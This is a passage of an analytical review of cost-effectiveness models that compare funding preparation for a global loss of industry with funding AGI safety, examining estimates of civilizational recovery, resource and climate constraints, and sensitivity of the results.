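The $3 billion figure for AGI safety was always a rough estimate. The companion paper calls it conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion to AGI safety research, but one of the three sources cited for this is a news story about Microsoft investing $1 billion in OpenAI, a company whose main business is building AI. The same paper, using a 2017 source, puts spending on AGI safety at about $10 million a year, a rate at which reaching $3 billion would take three centuries. The 2017 figure is long out of date. A comparison for today's donors would need a current total and a decision about how much of the AI companies' own spending counts as safety.

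Another problem is that the model treats an AGI catastrophe and a collapse of industry as if they could not affect each other, which the authors compare to studying two separate universes. A collapse of industry before AGI arrived could delay AGI for a long time or prevent it altogether, and this interaction matters more the nearer AGI is.

### Outside reviews

Most outside assessments of ALLFED's numbers concern its work on food. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates, including its probability of cost overruns. Sempere called the review "fairly uncertain" and didn't offer an alternative figure for ranking ALLFED against other organisations.

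The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published evaluations of the companion paper in May 2023, with an overview by Taylor (2023), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), the authors wrote that they hoped better-equipped outside researchers would address the assumptions and problems the reviewers had raised.

The most useful check is someone else's estimate. In *Speedrun*, Buhl estimated that spending about $260 million on pilot projects for quickly scaling up food production after a catastrophe would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or about 0.4 trillionths per dollar. Buhl called the estimate "extremely rough", and its 70% confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, but Buhl still thought the pilots were probably worth doing.

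In the companion paper, the average benefit of preparing food for a world without sunlight ranges from 2 to 2,000 trillionths per dollar in one version and from 30 to 800 in the other. Buhl's central figure is below both ranges and close to the middle of the paper's range for AGI safety, which would make the two causes about equally good. Part of the gap may arise because Buhl assessed only pilots and counted only existential risk, while the authors counted any lasting loss of potential.

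Buhl's figure is much closer to the middle of Sandberg's range for the electricity package (about 0.9 trillionths per dollar) than to the middle of Model 1's (about 35 trillionths), though it is not a direct estimate for radios and ox carts.

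## Whether civilization would recover, and what is lost if it does not

A few decades without industry could kill a large part of the world's population. But if civilization then recovered fully, the interruption would be brief compared with a future lasting millions of years. Nearly all the estimated value of preparation therefore depends on the chance that some of the damage would be permanent.

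Denkenberger and colleagues thought that losing industry was unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied the question at several research groups, takes a similar view of global catastrophes in general (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). Denkenberger and colleagues' argument depends on what might follow the loss of industry. Anthropological civilization may collapse too, meaning people would no longer live in cities or cooperate beyond the clan. Humanity might then never rebuild, or a supervolcano or asteroid might kill the survivors before they could. Or people might rebuild a society that stays worse than today's, such as a totalitarian one.

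Preparation mostly affects the middle of this chain. Radio broadcasts and tested instructions would help people keep their cities and governments, and rebuilding industry from there is much easier than starting from scattered clans.

The authors gave three reasons why civilization might not recover from a collapse. People have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels and minerals, the climate may be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years, and technological and economic knowledge could disappear for good.

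### Whether "unlikely" fits the numbers

A commenter on the draft by Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether these reasons had produced the model's figures for lost potential. Tieman replied that the figures came from the conference poll, and described the reasons as evidence that recovery from a collapse "is unlikely to occur".

This is a stronger claim than the draft's, which was only that humanity "might not recover". It is also hard to reconcile with the average losses of 16% in the poll and 7% in Sandberg's estimate. If every global loss of industry led to a collapse, and recovery usually failed, the average loss would be above 50%.

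Tieman was talking about recovery after civilization has collapsed, while the 16% and 7% estimates apply once industry is lost, whether or not a collapse follows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilizational risk, recommends stating such conditions explicitly.

Suppose, for illustration, that a failed recovery costs humanity its whole potential and that nothing else does lasting harm. The expected loss is then the chance that a collapse follows multiplied by the chance that recovery fails:

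| Chance that collapse follows loss of industry | Chance of failed recovery that gives a 16% loss | Chance of failed recovery that gives a 7% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 35% |
| 10% | impossible | 70% |

Tieman's claim that recovery would be unlikely fits the model only if losing industry leads to collapse less than 32% of the time on the poll's figure, or less than 14% on Sandberg's. The authors may have believed that collapse is this rare, but in their 2021 pandemic scenario, large-scale civilization collapses without preparation. If that is the normal outcome, their numbers imply that humanity would recover 84% of the time on the poll's figure, or 93% on Sandberg's.

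### How likely recovery is

The most detailed estimate comes from Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), which she drafted in 2019 and 2020. She considered survivors who had lost farming as well as industry and put their chance of recovering technological civilization at 97% to 99.99%.

Rodriguez first estimated how long people would take to industrialize if history restarted at the beginning of farming. Her main guess was 10,000 years and her pessimistic one was 90,000. Survivors would have books, ruins and scrap to learn from, so she expected them to be 3 to 90 times faster. That gives a recovery time of between 100 and 33,000 years.

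She then compared this with the rate of natural extinction, which the survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests is below one in 870,000 a year. Her results match a simple model in which recovery and extinction each occur at random at a constant rate. If recovery takes an average of T years, the chance that it comes before extinction is 870,000 ÷ (870,000 + T). If T is 30,000, the chance is about 97%.

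This calculation has two weak points. It counts only natural extinction as failure, so it assumes that people would always rebuild if they survived long enough. The largest part of the speed-up, a factor of 5 to 10, also comes from institutions and values that she expected to outlast the collapse, which she called "very speculative". Without that factor, recovery in the pessimistic case could take about 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery would fall to 84%.

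However, people who lost only industry would still have farms. Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, notes that recovery time depends on how much a society has lost and what level it needs to regain. Survivors who still farm would have less to regain than those Rodriguez considered.

Her draft and later work also bear on the three reasons, of which fuel is probably the most serious. Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* summarizes the chapter on recovery in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. The video concludes that even 80 million survivors would probably rebuild industry, though this might take centuries. But it also warns that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast, and that without it so few people would have "an incredibly hard time industrializing".

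Rodriguez was less worried about coal. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, and miners can reach surface coal without advanced technology. But that mine used modern machines, so its output is better evidence that accessible coal remains than that survivors could mine it quickly. Survivors could also burn charcoal and use wind and water power. The authors themselves noted that landfills contain plenty of minerals.

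A commenter on her draft made a better case for the fuel problem, arguing that if energy and materials cost too much, the economy might never grow faster than the population, and people would stay poor indefinitely. Her calculation leaves out permanent failures of this kind.

The climate reason is also somewhat persuasive. Farming began in several regions within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez inferred that people would soon take up farming again in a stable climate, but the same history suggests that an unstable climate might prevent this. She later raised her estimate of the chance of stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to fall.

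Warming that extreme now looks improbable. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, puts the most likely warming at around 2.7°C and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. A collapse of industry would also cut emissions. A natural return to ice-age conditions remains possible, but it matters mainly if recovery takes many thousands of years.

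Lost knowledge looks like the weakest reason to doubt that civilization would recover. Rodriguez counted 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in dry air, and an electromagnetic pulse wouldn't damage paper. Still, an example to copy isn't always enough. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez also expected small groups of survivors to lose skills learned mainly by practice.

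More recently, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, studied repeated collapses by simulating ten possible futures over 1,000 years. The results depended most on how fast a civilization used up its resources and what share of them it recovered after a collapse.

In one scenario simulated by Blanco and colleagues, society starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it collapses after about 470 years if no outside shock comes first. It lies dormant for 70 years, restarts with a tenth of its original resources, and collapses again about 47 years later. If it restarted with a fifth, it would last about 93 years. They chose these values to fit imagined societies, not historical data. Civilization also always restarts in their simulation, so it can't be used to judge whether a real one would. But it does show how a civilization might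 recover once and then collapse again, and Rodriguez also doubted that natural resources would last through many collapses.

### What a loss of far future potential means

Nobody answered the question on the post about how a percentage loss of potential relates to existential risk. The answer depends on which outcomes the percentage includes. The percentage is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the share of potential that each outcome would destroy by the chance of that outcome and adding up the results.

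A 7% loss could therefore mean any of these:

- a 7% chance of losing everything, which adds seven percentage points of existential risk
- a certainty that the future will be 7% worse, which adds no existential risk, since the term covers only the destruction or drastic reduction of humanity's potential
- a 2% chance of losing everything and otherwise a future about 5% worse.

A donor who cares only about expected value can treat all three the same, but one who specifically wants to prevent extinction or permanent collapse can't. If civilization fully recovered, very little would be lost on this measure. If the future lasts a million years and its value is spread evenly, a delay of 1,000 years would lose 0.1% of that value.

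Rodriguez's odds help estimate the chance of losing everything, but not how much worse a rebuilt world might be.

### Whether a rebuilt world would be worse

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, summarized his view in a comment on the post by A Happier World. He thought extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery were both unlikely, though he couldn't rule either out. He considered it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

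Denkenberger and colleagues similarly suggested that the trauma of a collapse could make later catastrophes more likely, and that AGI could make worse values permanent. They acknowledged that losing industry would delay AGI considerably, so those values might fade before it arrived.

The commenter who had asked Tieman about recovery thought that trauma might instead make people guard against future catastrophes. Tieman replied that survivors would be struggling for food, water and shelter, and that without modern technology they probably couldn't coordinate globally. Harsh conditions might also favor stable, repressive societies, especially if the dominant groups still had some of the old technology. He added that there were "a lot of unknowns".

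Tieman's answer is convincing for the first few generations. But a civilization that had rebuilt its technology could coordinate again, and the memory of the collapse might well make it more careful, as the commenter suggested. Lasting global repression also seems hard without modern technology. When Rodriguez considered whether survivors might ban technology altogether, she thought that worldwide coercion probably requires advanced weapons and surveillance. The danger would be greater once a recovering world regained that technology, because its leaders might then be able to stay in power.

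Any estimate of how much worse such a world would be is a guess. The commenter who had raised the problem of costly fuel put the total loss of potential from global catastrophes at around 10%, partly because of worse values. That is close to the poll's 16% and Sandberg's 7%, which are also opinions.

### Whether losing industry could help

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the analysis left out the possibility that losing industry might improve humanity's prospects. The commenter argued that a collapse would slow AI safety research less than research that makes AI more capable, which depends more on supercomputers. A delay of a thousand years would also be a very small loss compared with everything humanity might eventually achieve. The commenter suggested setting this possibility aside, not wanting to give anyone a reason to cause a collapse.

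One of the authors agreed that losing industry could be beneficial, but replied that it would leave humanity more exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids. A world without industry could also support far fewer safety researchers, and they would have to work with pen and paper. If anthropological civilization collapsed too, nobody would work on AI safety.

The reply about natural risks is weak. At one extinction per 870,000 years, a delay of 1,000 years adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, while the expected loss from AGI is about 5% in the AGI safety submodel. The delay would offset this added risk if it cut the loss from AGI by about a fortieth. The point about research is stronger, because a world that had stopped working on AI safety would face the same problem later, possibly with worse institutions.

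The author also suggested that the model could allow for this possibility through its moral hazard input. But that input would have to exceed 100% before preparation did more harm than good, and it runs only from −3% to 3% in Model 1. Sandberg set it to zero in Model 2. The lognormal ranges for lost potential can't go below zero, so the published confidences leave out the chance that losing industry would help.

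### What optimism about recovery does to the result

Suppose a global loss of industry has a 25% chance of causing a collapse, and recovery then has a 0.3% chance of failing, which is within Rodriguez's range. If a rebuilt world would be no worse than today's, the expected loss is about 0.075% of far future potential, roughly a hundredth of Sandberg's 7%.

The authors didn't publish results for losses this small. The figures below are a new calculation, using the same lognormal method as before and reducing all of Model 2's far-future losses:

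| Model 2's losses | Confidence, next dollar | Confidence, average dollar | Ratio, next dollar | Ratio, average dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 99% | 74% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Cut tenfold | 93% | 37% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 68% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.002 |

With the hundredfold cut, the case for the whole package disappears. The comparison is closer for the next dollar, which would still do more good spent on preparation about 68% of the time, although the ratio of 0.2 favors AGI safety. That ratio is so low because a few extreme runs raise AGI safety's mean. With the lower mean implied by its published range, the ratio would be about 1.

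Model 1 is less sensitive. After the same cut, the confidence it gives is about 91% for the next dollar and 56% for the average dollar.

In Model 2, the next dollar does more expected good if spent on preparation than on AGI safety, as long as a global loss of industry would reduce far future potential by more than about 0.35%, a twentieth of Sandberg's estimate. Even if civilization were certain to recover, the loss would reach that threshold if the rebuilt world were permanently 0.35% worse than today's.
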